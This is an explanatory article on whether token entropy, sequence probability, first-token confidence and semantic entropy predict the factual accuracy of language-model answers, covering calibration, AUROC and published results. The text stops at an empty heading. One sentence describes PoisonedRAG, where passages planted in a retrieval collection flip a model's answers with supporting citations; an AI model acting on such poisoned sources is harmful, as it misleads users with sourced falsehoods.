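# Whether entropy and confidence predict the factual accuracy of language model outputs

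## What is being measured: probability, entropy, accuracy and verifiability

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, and before each piece it assigns a probability to every candidate. Researchers who study uncertainty estimation turn these probabilities into confidence scores, hoping to separate likely truths from likely errors before anyone checks them. If this works, someone with a hundred answers, ten of them wrong, could use the scores to decide which ones to check.

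A language model's probabilities reflect which words tend to follow which, but whether a statement is true depends on the world, so the probabilities are not guaranteed to predict accuracy. Finding out whether they do takes experiments, which need definitions of both probability and accuracy.

### How a model chooses the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. It has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. The network uses the prompt and whatever the model has already written to compute a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and have no fixed sum. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

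*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through this calculation for a toy customer-service system with four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. Their logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The exponentials of these logits are 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, which sum to about 19.13. Looking up the order therefore has a probability of 12.18/19.13, or 0.637, and the other three have probabilities of 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

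Those four numbers are the next-token distribution. A separate routine, the decoder, chooses the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the toy system would deny the request about once in fifty runs. Some decoders exclude unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The decoder then adds the chosen token to the text, and the network scores the whole vocabulary again.

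A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ possible continuations of twenty tokens, too many to list with their probabilities. Every practical measure of confidence therefore uses something more limited, such as the token probabilities of a single answer, the confidence a model reports when asked, or a handful of sampled answers. Semantic entropy, for instance, measures how far sampled answers differ in meaning.

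Temperature (T) reshapes the distribution before the draw. The software divides every logit by T and then applies softmax. A value below 1 widens the gaps between candidates and a value above 1 narrows them, but the candidates stay in the same order.

### Entropy

Token entropy condenses the whole distribution into one number:

H = −Σ p log p

The entropy sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. With four tokens and natural logarithms, if one token has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the most likely token contributes 0.97 × 0.030 = 0.030 and each of the others contributes 0.01 × 4.605 = 0.046, for a total of 0.17. If all four have probability 0.25, each contributes 0.25 × 1.386 = 0.347, and the total is 1.39, the maximum for four tokens. The maximum for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is 10.8. Some papers use base-2 logarithms, which makes every entropy 1.44 times larger.

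Here are Hydari and Iqbal's four tokens at three temperatures, with the entropy of each row:

| T | Look up | Escalate | Clarify | Deny | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 0.96 |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 1.24 |

The entropy more than doubles from top to bottom, although the logits are the same throughout. Entropies can therefore be compared only at the same temperature. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) avoids this problem by computing entropy from the unscaled distribution, whatever temperature the decoder used.

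*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) makes clear that entropy is a property of a position in the text, not of the token sampled there. If the toy system samples the denial at T = 1, that token's probability is 0.019, but the entropy at that step is still 0.96.

Wang and colleagues also measured entropy on over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with about 8 billion parameters, generated while reasoning through competition mathematics problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, which means that the model gave nearly all the probability to one token. Only a fifth exceeded 0.672, which is close to the entropy of two equally likely tokens (0.69, if the logarithms are natural). Entropy tended to be high on words such as "however", "thus" and "suppose", where the reasoning can change direction, and low on word endings and fragments of code and formulas.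 Much of the entropy therefore reflects uncertainty about how to continue, and has little to do with whether a fact is right.

High entropy is ambiguous even when the question is factual, because two kinds of uncertainty spread out the model's probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish uncertainty that comes from the question, which may have several good answers, from uncertainty that comes from a gap in the model's knowledge.

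Outsiders can compute token entropy only where a model's owner makes token probabilities available, and the leading companies mostly do not. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI has withdrawn them from its reasoning models, Google has switched them off for Gemini 3, and Anthropic never offered them. Control over sampling is shrinking too. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the model ignores any temperature developers set. This is why so much of the evidence comes from open models, many of them small. A finding about entropy in an 8-billion-parameter model may not hold for the strongest systems of 2026, and outside researchers often cannot check.

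### Accuracy, verifiability and fluency

A claim is factually accurate if it agrees with the world. Experimenters usually approximate this by comparing a model's answer with a reference answer. The comparison is easy when the question asks for a date but hard when it asks for an essay, because many different essays would be acceptable. This is partly why most of the research uses questions with short answers.

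A claim is verifiable if a reader can check it against a source that supports it. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, took the term from Wikipedia and made it a standard for search engines that write their own answers. The citations in an answer should fully support every statement about the outside world, and each citation should support the statement it accompanies. A true sentence with no citation fails this standard, even if a reader could confirm it elsewhere.

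To decide whether a source supports a sentence, Liu and colleagues used a test from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A source P supports a sentence s if an ordinary reader would accept the statement "According to P, s", even if this takes a little reasoning. For example, a page that gives George Harrison's date of birth as February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album as November 1968 supports the sentence that he was 25 when the album came out. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately don't consider whether P is right.

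A sentence that says ordinary human cells have 48 chromosomes and cites the zoologist T. S. Painter can be verified against its source but is false, because the source is wrong. In 1923 Painter counted 24 chromosomes in human sperm-forming cells, and doubling gives 48 for an ordinary cell. Nobody disputed that number for more than thirty years, until Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan counted 46 in 1955.

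Fluency is how well a text reads. Liu and colleagues asked annotators how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, that a response was "fluent and cohesive". In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024), annotators counted misprints, incoherent sentences and abrupt transitions. People can give such ratings or count such errors without knowing anything about the subject, so a high fluency rating carries no information about truth. The same goes for ratings of how helpful an answer seems, since annotators may not know enough to catch a mistake.

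Each sentence in this table has one of the properties and lacks the other two:

| Sentence | Source given | Accurate | Verifiable | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Of chromosome in human cell 46 it have." | none | yes | no | no |
| "Human cell have 48 chromosome." | Painter's 1923 paper | no | yes | no |
| "Every human cell carries 44 chromosomes, as biologists have long known." | none | no | no | yes |

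A claim can be verifiable, in the sense that a source supports it, and still be false. Wikipedia's policy on sources for years set its threshold at "verifiability, not truth", and its essay *Verifiable but not false* was written largely to correct the impression that truth did not matter on Wikipedia. An attacker can also cause a language model to give false answers that have sources. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an attack, PoisonedRAG, in which a handful of passages planted in the collection a model searches flipped its answers about 90% of the time. A model under such an attack can cite a real document that supports its false claim. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) points out the opposite failure, in which an answer is correct but its citations do not support it.

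*Cited but Not Verified* (2026), an evaluation of research reports written by 14 models, shows that citations in current systems can look good without supporting the claims they accompany. For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of the links worked, and every leading model scored above 80% on whether the linked page was relevant. Yet scores on the fact check ranged from 24% for the open model OSS-120B to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The paper calls this last measure factual accuracy, but it measures verifiability, because the score depends on whether the linked page backs the claim.

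*How Decoding Strategies Affect the Verifiability of Generated Text* (2019) counts a sentence as verified if evidence either supports or refutes it, so the claim about 44 chromosomes would qualify.

### Calibration and ranking

Confidence scores are calibrated if answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone decide which answers to check, because right and wrong answers have the same score.

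The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, then average the gap between each bin's mean confidence and its share of correct answers, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. The always-0.7 model has an ECE of zero, the best possible.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking instead. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. A tie counts as half a win, so the always-0.7 model, which ties every time, gets 0.5, the same as guessing.

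Suppose a model's three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and its two wrong answers score 0.7 and 0.3. Matching each correct answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. The correct answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving all five scores would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on their order.

The same five answers show that ECE depends on how answers are grouped into bins. The ECE is 0.02 if all five share one bin, with a mean confidence of 0.62 and an accuracy of 0.60, but 0.38 if each answer has its own bin. Real studies have far more answers, which reduces the problem, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that the result still depends on a choice of bins that authors rarely justify.

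In practice, a model can do well on one of these two properties and poorly on the other. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested a Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose questions take several steps to answer. The model's ECE was 0.305, which is poor, but its AUROC was 0.84. Another version, with extra training in stating its confidence, had an ECE of 0.10 on the web-search questions of MS MARCO but an AUROC of only 0.65. The questions and the type of score both differ, so these results don't show which method is better, but anyone who saw only the ECE figures would pick the wrong model for sorting good answers from bad.

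Researchers disagree about whether calibration or ranking matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense favour calibration, arguing that a deployed system needs meaningful confidence numbers. They found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though OpenAI had published some for GPT-4. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC, because the confidence a model reports is often on the wrong scale but may still rank answers sensibly. AUROC is the better fit for testing whether more confident outputs are more accurate, because rescaling can correct a bad scale afterwards, given enough answers known to be right or wrong, but can't fix a bad ranking.

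AUROC values tend to make confidence measures look more useful than they are. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that gets a quarter of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. Withholding its least confident answers until the error rate falls to 5% would also withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the share of correct answers withheld is still about 28%, and it becomes negligible only from about 0.95. Published values for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reports a barely higher value for closed models. It trains a separate model to judge responses without access to the original model's probabilities, and this judge scored 0.862 on new responses from the seven models it had learned from.

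Three questions remain to be answered with evidence. The first is whether outputs are more often true when the model is more confident in them, and on which measure of confidence. The second is what happens to the claims in an answer when the prompt requires sources for them. The third is how an experiment can show that a reader can check a text, without mistaking good writing for verifiability.

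## Scores read from a single answer

A model computes probabilities for every token it writes, so some confidence scores can be calculated from a single answer with almost no extra compute. They don't require generating a second answer for comparison or asking the model how sure it is. Researchers must choose which tokens to count and how to combine them, and different choices can give the same answer very different scores.

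### From token probabilities to one number

Let p₁, p₂, …, pₙ be the probabilities that the model gave to the n tokens of its answer. Sequence probability is their product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

An answer's sequence probability is the product of its token probabilities, so an answer with three tokens at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.99 has a sequence probability of about 0.45. Using this number as a confidence score assumes that a model which has learned a fact well will put most of its probability on one string. The score also favours short answers, because each extra token multiplies the product by a number no greater than 1.

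The length-corrected form takes the nth root of the product, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

P^(1/n)

For the three tokens above, the geometric mean is 0.76. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is 1 divided by this number and therefore ranks answers the same way. Length correction gives every token equal weight, but the accuracy of "The war ended in 1648" depends almost entirely on the year. If nine tokens of an answer have probability 0.99 and the tenth, which carries the fact, has 0.3, the geometric mean is 0.88. An answer whose ten tokens all have probability 0.88 gets the same score.

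Mean token entropy averages the entropy at each position, so it takes in the alternatives as well as the tokens the model chose:

(H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ) / n

*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* uses "entropy production rate" for a version of entropy calculated from only the few most probable tokens at each position, because commercial providers return only those (OpenAI returns at most 20). This loses little, since in 180,000 tokens generated by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open model, all the candidates outside the top ten together typically had less than 0.01% of the probability.

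Maximum token entropy is the largest of H₁, …, Hₙ. Using it assumes that one uncertain token is enough to make an answer suspect, so high entropy on a year isn't averaged away by low entropy on nine easy words. However, uncertainty about wording raises the score just as much as uncertainty about a fact.

First-token confidence ignores everything after the start of the answer. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, skip any spaces, punctuation and labels such as "Answer:", take the 100 most probable tokens at the next position, rescale their probabilities to sum to 1, and compute

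φ = 1 − H / log 100

The result is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. Using this score assumes that the first token determines the model's answer. That is reasonable for "Who wrote Hamlet?", but less so when the candidates are John Adams and John Quincy Adams, whose names share a first token.

### Different wordings of one answer

All these scores describe strings of tokens, and one fact can take many strings. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France and it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.3 and "The capital is Paris" 0.15. The probability that it will say Paris is 0.95, but no string gets more than 0.5:

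| Answer | Tokens | Sequence probability | Length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "It's Paris" | 3 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| "The capital is Paris" | 4 | 0.15 | 0.62 |

Length correction doesn't solve the problem. It only changes which wording comes out on top, although all three make the same claim.

First-token confidence, φ, also fails to distinguish uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about the answer. If the remaining 0.05 goes to a single other token, the entropy at the first position is 1.14 and φ is 0.75. If the three openings were instead "Paris", "Lyon" and "Marseille", with the same probabilities, the model would be unsure which city is the capital, but φ would still be 0.75. Semantic entropy avoids this problem by grouping sampled answers by meaning, but it requires generating several answers.

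*Learned Hallucination Detection* reports that entropy production rate can also raise false alarms in real answers when a model is uncertain about style or sentence structure, especially near the beginning of an answer.

### How well the scores rank short answers

Gabriel and Wang tested whether a score from one token could replace sampling ten extra answers. They used three open, instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and 1,000 questions each from the trivia collections PopQA and TriviaQA. The models answered closed-book, and a larger Qwen model marked their answers against the accepted ones. For comparison, Gabriel and Wang sampled ten more answers to each question and measured how many agreed in meaning with the original. They also asked the models to state their confidence from 0 to 100.

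Averaged over the six combinations of model and dataset, the AUROC was 0.820 for first-token confidence, 0.793 for agreement in meaning among the samples, and 0.700 for stated confidence. First-token confidence beat agreement by a statistically significant margin in only three of the six combinations, so it is safer to conclude that it does about as well with roughly an eleventh of the computation for generation. The two scores also overlap heavily, since combining them raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average.

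The scores behind this average differ greatly between the datasets. First-token confidence scored 0.875 on PopQA, where the models answered about a quarter of the questions correctly, and 0.764 on TriviaQA, where they answered 59% correctly. For Qwen on TriviaQA, stated confidence scored slightly higher than first-token confidence, at 0.774 compared with 0.772.

Gabriel and Wang did not test sequence probability, which costs no more than their own score. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, compared all the main single-pass scores on the same answers from Qwen2.5-7B. Their four tasks were questions in several languages (MLQA), arithmetic word problems (SVAMP), TriviaQA, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. These are the AUROCs, with first-token probability in place of first-token entropy:

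| Score | MLQA | SVAMP | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 0.580 | 0.721 | 0.806 | 0.590 | 0.674 |
| Sequence probability | 0.812 | 0.791 | 0.811 | 0.619 | 0.758 |
| Length-corrected probability | 0.694 | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.619 | 0.719 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.697 | 0.816 | 0.796 | 0.626 | 0.734 |
| Maximum token entropy | 0.745 | 0.763 | 0.820 | 0.613 | 0.735 |

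On TriviaQA, the scores perform about equally well. On MLQA, the first-token score is almost useless, and plain sequence probability does much better. No score works well on TruthfulQA, where the model answered only 86 of 817 questions correctly. A score that does well on trivia may therefore do badly elsewhere, and the first-token score in particular needs testing on each new kind of question.

Xu and colleagues also found that among answers with similar average uncertainty, those with a sharp local spike were wrong more often. Their score, which combines spikes, position and token probabilities, raised the mean AUROC to 0.772, or 0.792 after training on labelled answers.

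*Learned Hallucination Detection* also found that training helped, but some of the gain was specific to the training questions. Across four open models of 8 to 24 billion parameters, entropy production rate had AUROCs between 0.746 and 0.814 on TriviaQA. A version that also used the spikes, and learned how to weight each token rank from labelled TriviaQA answers, had AUROCs between 0.820 and 0.858. On a different collection, WebQuestions, the trained version's AUROCs were only 0.648 to 0.732, though still higher than the untrained version's.

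When a model reasons before it answers, the probabilities of the answer tokens are a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The final number usually had a probability near 1, whether or not it was right, because the reasoning had already determined it. For example, a model that has wrongly written "17 + 26 = 53, so the answer is" will almost certainly write 53 next. Averaging over the whole text, including the reasoning, gave better-calibrated scores for every combination of model and dataset, though some of the differences were within the margin of error.

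### The Calibrated Entropy Score

A raw entropy of 0.4 means little on its own, since it might be high for one model and low for another. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, deal with this by comparing each answer with answers known to be right. Their Calibrated Entropy Score works as follows:

1. Have the model answer a set of questions, and have a person or another model label each answer right or wrong. Villani and colleagues used GPT-4.1-nano as the judge.
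2. Discard the wrong answers and pool the entropies of all the tokens in the right ones. This gives a reference curve F, where F(z) is the share of those tokens with an entropy of z or less.
3. For a new answer, compute the mean and maximum token entropy and look up both on the curve.
4. Multiply the two results and take the square root: √(F(mean) × F(maximum)).

If an answer's mean entropy is higher than that of 80% of the reference tokens and its maximum entropy is higher than that of 98% of them, the score is √(0.80 × 0.98), or 0.89. Users choose a threshold and treat answers that score above it as suspect.

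The method comes with a mathematical guarantee, which has limited reach. Villani and colleagues prove that the reference curve becomes accurate quickly as the number of right answers grows. With 500 of them, the chance that the curve is off by more than 0.1 at any point is below one in 10,000. They also prove that false alarms and missed errors both become exponentially rarer as answers get longer. The upper limit on the false-alarm rate is

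exp(−2mg² / (log d)²)

where m is the number of tokens in the answer, d is the size of the vocabulary, and g is how far the threshold for mean entropy lies above the average for right answers. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and a g of 0.5, the limit is 96% for a ten-token answer and doesn't fall to 5% until about 700 tokens. Actual false alarms may be much rarer, but for short answers the guarantee promises almost nothing.

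The proofs also treat token entropies as independent draws from a fixed distribution, which is only roughly true of real text. The result about missed errors assumes that wrong answers have higher entropy than right ones, so it can't be evidence that they do. If a model has learned something false and repeats it with low entropy, the method can't catch the error.

Villani and colleagues tested the score on ten models, from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4.1, using eight question sets and 500 answers for each combination of model and question set. The entropies of right and wrong answers differed significantly in 72 of the 80 combinations, but the two cumulative curves were at most 0.10 apart in the median case. A difference this small is detectable across thousands of tokens but is not enough to sort individual answers reliably. Averaged over the eight question sets, the score's AUROC was 0.664 for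 Llama-3-8B, against 0.660 for perplexity, and 0.677 for GPT-4o-mini, against 0.674. These slight gains may be overstated, because the researchers used the same 500 answers to build the curve and to test it.

The labels were almost unnecessary, since a version that pooled right and wrong answers had AUROCs within 0.002 of the labelled version's on every dataset for these two models. The calibration set puts the score on a common scale, which helps in setting a threshold, but it does little to improve the ranking. Villani and colleagues add that the method weakens on answers of fewer than ten tokens, which include most answers to trivia questions.

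### Finding the false details in a biography

A longer text usually mixes true and false details, and readers need to know which ones to check. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) introduces HalluEntity, a benchmark for detecting the false ones. It consists of 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, divided into 18,785 short units such as a date, a place or an ordinary word. Of these units, 15% are false. In "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", for instance, the date is right but the place is wrong.

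Yeh and colleagues gave the biographies to 17 open models and computed the probability each model assigned to every token, because they did not have ChatGPT's own probabilities. With Llama3-8B, both token probability and token entropy had an AUROC of 0.57, barely better than guessing. At the best threshold, entropy flagged 86% of the false units, but only 17% of the flagged units were false, compared with 15% of all units. These figures imply that entropy also flagged roughly three-quarters of the true units.

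One reason is that names, dates and places are hard to predict even when they are right, since many others could fit the same spot. Another is that uncertainty and error peak in different parts of a sentence. The models were least certain about the first few words, where only 9% of words were false, and became more confident towards the last six, where 36% were false.

Larger models were rarely much better at this, but taking account of context helped. The Focus method scores only keywords, adjusts for how rare each word is, and carries uncertainty forward from earlier words to later ones that depend on them. It raised the AUROC to 0.78 and the share of alarms that were correct to 38%. It still flagged accurate details, such as "American" and the film title "A Bronx Tale" in an actress's biography.

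These results show that a high-entropy word in a paragraph is weak evidence of a factual error. The much higher AUROCs on trivia come from answers that contain little besides the fact being tested. Because the models scored text written by ChatGPT, the results do not directly test whether a model's uncertainty predicts that model's own mistakes.

### The same answer under different prompts

Every token probability depends on the text before it, including the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured this effect by keeping each answer fixed and changing only the prompt. Five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions from four datasets, under a prompt that asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. Kim and Kang then computed each answer's length-corrected probability after that prompt and after the question alone.

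After the bare question, the average token-probability score was 0.149 and its AUROC was 0.568. After the original prompt, the average was 0.732 and the AUROC was 0.757, although the answers were identical. The models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, which is higher than that of token probability after the bare question but lower than that after the original prompt. The same kind of shift between prompts appeared in four larger models of up to 72 billion parameters.

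Kim and Kang found that most of the change came from asking for nothing but a short guess, even without any mention of confidence. Moving the word "Answer:" from the end of the prompt to the start of the model's reply had little effect. The likely explanation is again that an assistant tends to answer a bare question in a full sentence, so the lone word "Paris" is improbable however well the model has learned the fact. An instruction to give only the answer removes the competing sentences. This explanation also fits two other results. The shift was weaker in base models, which have no training in conversation, and it was much smaller under AUROC when the models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter.

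The score also depends on which answer is scored. Some researchers score the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own. After the original prompt, this lowered the score by 0.458 on average. Part of that drop is expected because many of the models' answers were wrong, but the score then doesn't apply to the answer the user would see.

To rank a model's answers, one should therefore use the token probabilities under the prompt that produced the answers, preferably a prompt that asks for a short answer. A threshold tuned under one prompt can't be trusted under another. Papers can also reach different conclusions about whether token probabilities or stated confidence is better simply because they used different prompts.

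### Which models still provide token probabilities

The leading companies mostly withhold token probabilities, but OpenAI still provides them for some models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove any request for token probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. Researchers can therefore still study single-pass scores on some recent OpenAI models, but only with reasoning switched off.

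In July 2025, Google announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) that developers could see the probabilities of Gemini's chosen tokens and their closest alternatives. Within about a year, the newest models no longer supported this feature. When a developer, J_Kvt, asked why on Google's forum (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*), the reply was that the change was intended. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash still provided the probabilities.

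Where a provider withholds token probabilities, outside researchers can still ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers.

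## Agreement among repeated answers

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence by asking it the same question several times and seeing how much the answers agree. In an example from *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024), a model that knows the capital of France answers Paris every time, while one that doesn't might answer Naples, Rome and Berlin.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales published an early method of this kind, SelfCheckGPT, in 2023. To check a response, it samples several others to the same prompt and scores each sentence of the first by how consistent it is with them. A cruder test in *SelfCheck-Eval* only counts words, and treats a response as suspect if many of its words are rare in the other samples. Semantic entropy instead gives one score per question, which measures how much the sampled answers vary in meaning.

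### How to compute semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023. The usual procedure is:

1. Sample several answers to the same prompt, typically ten, with the temperature above zero.
2. Test whether answers entail each other. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "She was born in March 1943" entails "She was born in 1943", but not the other way round, so these two do not count as having the same meaning. A small model trained to recognise entailment can do the test, or a general-purpose language model can.
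3. Sort the answers into groups. Take them one at a time and compare each with a member of every existing group. If the two entail each other, the answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
4. Estimate each group's probability. The discrete version uses the group's share of the samples. The other version adds up the length-corrected sequence probabilities of the answers in each group, then rescales the totals to sum to 1.
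5. Compute the entropy over the groups C: H = −Σ p(C) log p(C).

Suppose someone asks a model ten times when a bridge opened, and seven answers mean 1932, two mean 1930 and one means 1923. The three groups contribute 0.7 × 0.357, 0.2 × 1.609 and 0.1 × 2.303, so the semantic entropy is 0.80 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). Now suppose all ten answers mean 1932 but each is worded differently. The semantic entropy is then zero, while the entropy over strings is log 10, or 2.30 nats, the highest possible for ten samples.

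The maximum possible entropy depends on the number of samples, so *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the entropy by the logarithm of that number. The bridge question then scores 0.80/2.30, or 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The score is assigned to the question rather than to any one answer. Researchers usually generate the answer they want to judge separately from the samples, at a low temperature. If that answer were 1930, its score would still be 0.80, even though eight of the ten samples contradict it.

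### The 2024 study in Nature

Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal published the best-known version of the method in Nature in 2024, and their Oxford research group, OATML, describes the study in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). The researchers tested GPT-4, LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral on general-knowledge questions, biology and mathematics, and semantic entropy scored higher than every method they compared it with. They had changed the method since 2023 by weighting answers by probability, which worked much better in practice, adding the discrete version for models without token probabilities, and having the models answer in whole sentences.

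The study limits its claims to what the researchers call confabulations, arbitrary errors that change with the random seed. Semantic entropy can't detect a falsehood that the model learned in training and repeats every time. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024). *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA's common misconceptions.

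Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, fixed bugs in the Nature study's code and then followed its procedure closely. For Llama-2-7B, with five samples per question, discrete semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.730 on Natural Questions, 0.734 on TriviaQA, 0.756 on SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) and 0.849 on SVAMP (arithmetic problems). The probability of a single low-temperature answer had AUROCs between 0.583 and 0.631.

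That gap is larger than the one Gabriel and Wang found on short answers, where first-token confidence did about as well as agreement among samples. The difference is probably due in part to answer length, since a sentence-length answer can be worded in many more ways.

### Making do with fewer samples

Estimating entropy by counting answers is unreliable with few samples. If a model gives the same answer twice, the discrete estimate is zero, just as it would be after a hundred identical answers. Ciosek and colleagues replace the count with a Bayesian estimate, which starts from a prior belief about how probability is spread over meanings and updates it with each sample.

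For example, if a question has three possible answers and the prior counts as one imaginary sample of each, the expected entropy is 0.78 nats after two real samples that agree and 0.47 nats after ten that agree. The discrete estimate is zero in both cases.

The number of possible meanings is unknown, so the full method estimates a distribution for it from 200 other questions. It also adds up the sequence probabilities of the sampled answers that share a meaning and uses the total as a lower limit on that meaning's probability. If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and "It's Paris" 0.3, their shared meaning must have a probability of at least 0.8. The method can therefore work with a single sample, because an answer with a probability near 1 leaves little probability for any other answer.

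These are the AUROCs averaged over the four datasets:

| Model | Probability of one answer | Discrete, 2 samples | Bayesian, 2 samples | Discrete, 5 samples | Bayesian, 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The Bayesian estimate is clearly better with two samples, but most of the advantage is gone with five. Ciosek and colleagues also vary the number of samples, drawing more for a question while the estimate is still uncertain. On average, their method matched the original method's AUROC with 59% as many samples. But it requires sequence probabilities, so it can't reduce sampling for closed models whose providers withhold them.

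McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, approach the same problem with a method from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have yet to see from the number they have seen only once. If n samples contain k meanings, and f of those meanings appear once, the estimated total is

kn / (n − f)

For the bridge question this is 3 × 10 / (10 − 1), or about 3.3 meanings. McCabe and colleagues combined this formula with a second estimate, based on how strongly the answers entail one another, and used the result to correct the entropy. They tested five open models of 3.8 to 12 billion parameters on four datasets, using the entropy from 100 samples as the standard. With ten samples, the discrete version of the entropy was too low on average, and the correction brought it closer to the standard for every combination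 of model and dataset.

A better estimate of entropy doesn't necessarily detect errors better, though. In the same experiments, two estimates of the number of meanings, with no entropy calculation, ranked right and wrong answers better than semantic entropy did. Extra samples may not help much either. *Anchor and Check* (2026) found that, on three models, semantic entropy performed no better with ten samples than with five, and OATML suggests that about five are enough.

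### What it costs

OATML estimates that computing semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating a single answer. Most of that computation goes into generating the answers, but comparing them adds to it. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and each pair needs an entailment test in both directions, for up to 90 tests. Grouping the answers one at a time reduces the number of tests, and if all ten agree, only nine pairs need testing.

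Kossen and colleagues developed semantic entropy probes to avoid the repeated sampling. A probe is a simple classifier that takes as input a model's hidden states, the internal numbers the model computes while processing text. To train one, they had a model answer each question once and saved a hidden state, then sampled ten more answers and used them to label the question as having high or low semantic entropy. The probe learned to predict the label from the hidden state. Training didn't require anyone to mark answers right or wrong, and the trained probe adds almost no computation to generating one answer. It can make its prediction before the model generates its first token.

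The models had about 4 to 70 billion parameters. On kinds of questions absent from their training, these probes detected errors better than probes that Kossen and colleagues trained directly on right and wrong answers, but they did worse than methods that sample. The probes also need access to hidden states, so they can't be used on closed models. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) likewise moves computation from use to training, but predicts the whole distribution over meanings instead of one number.

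### Mistakes in the grouping

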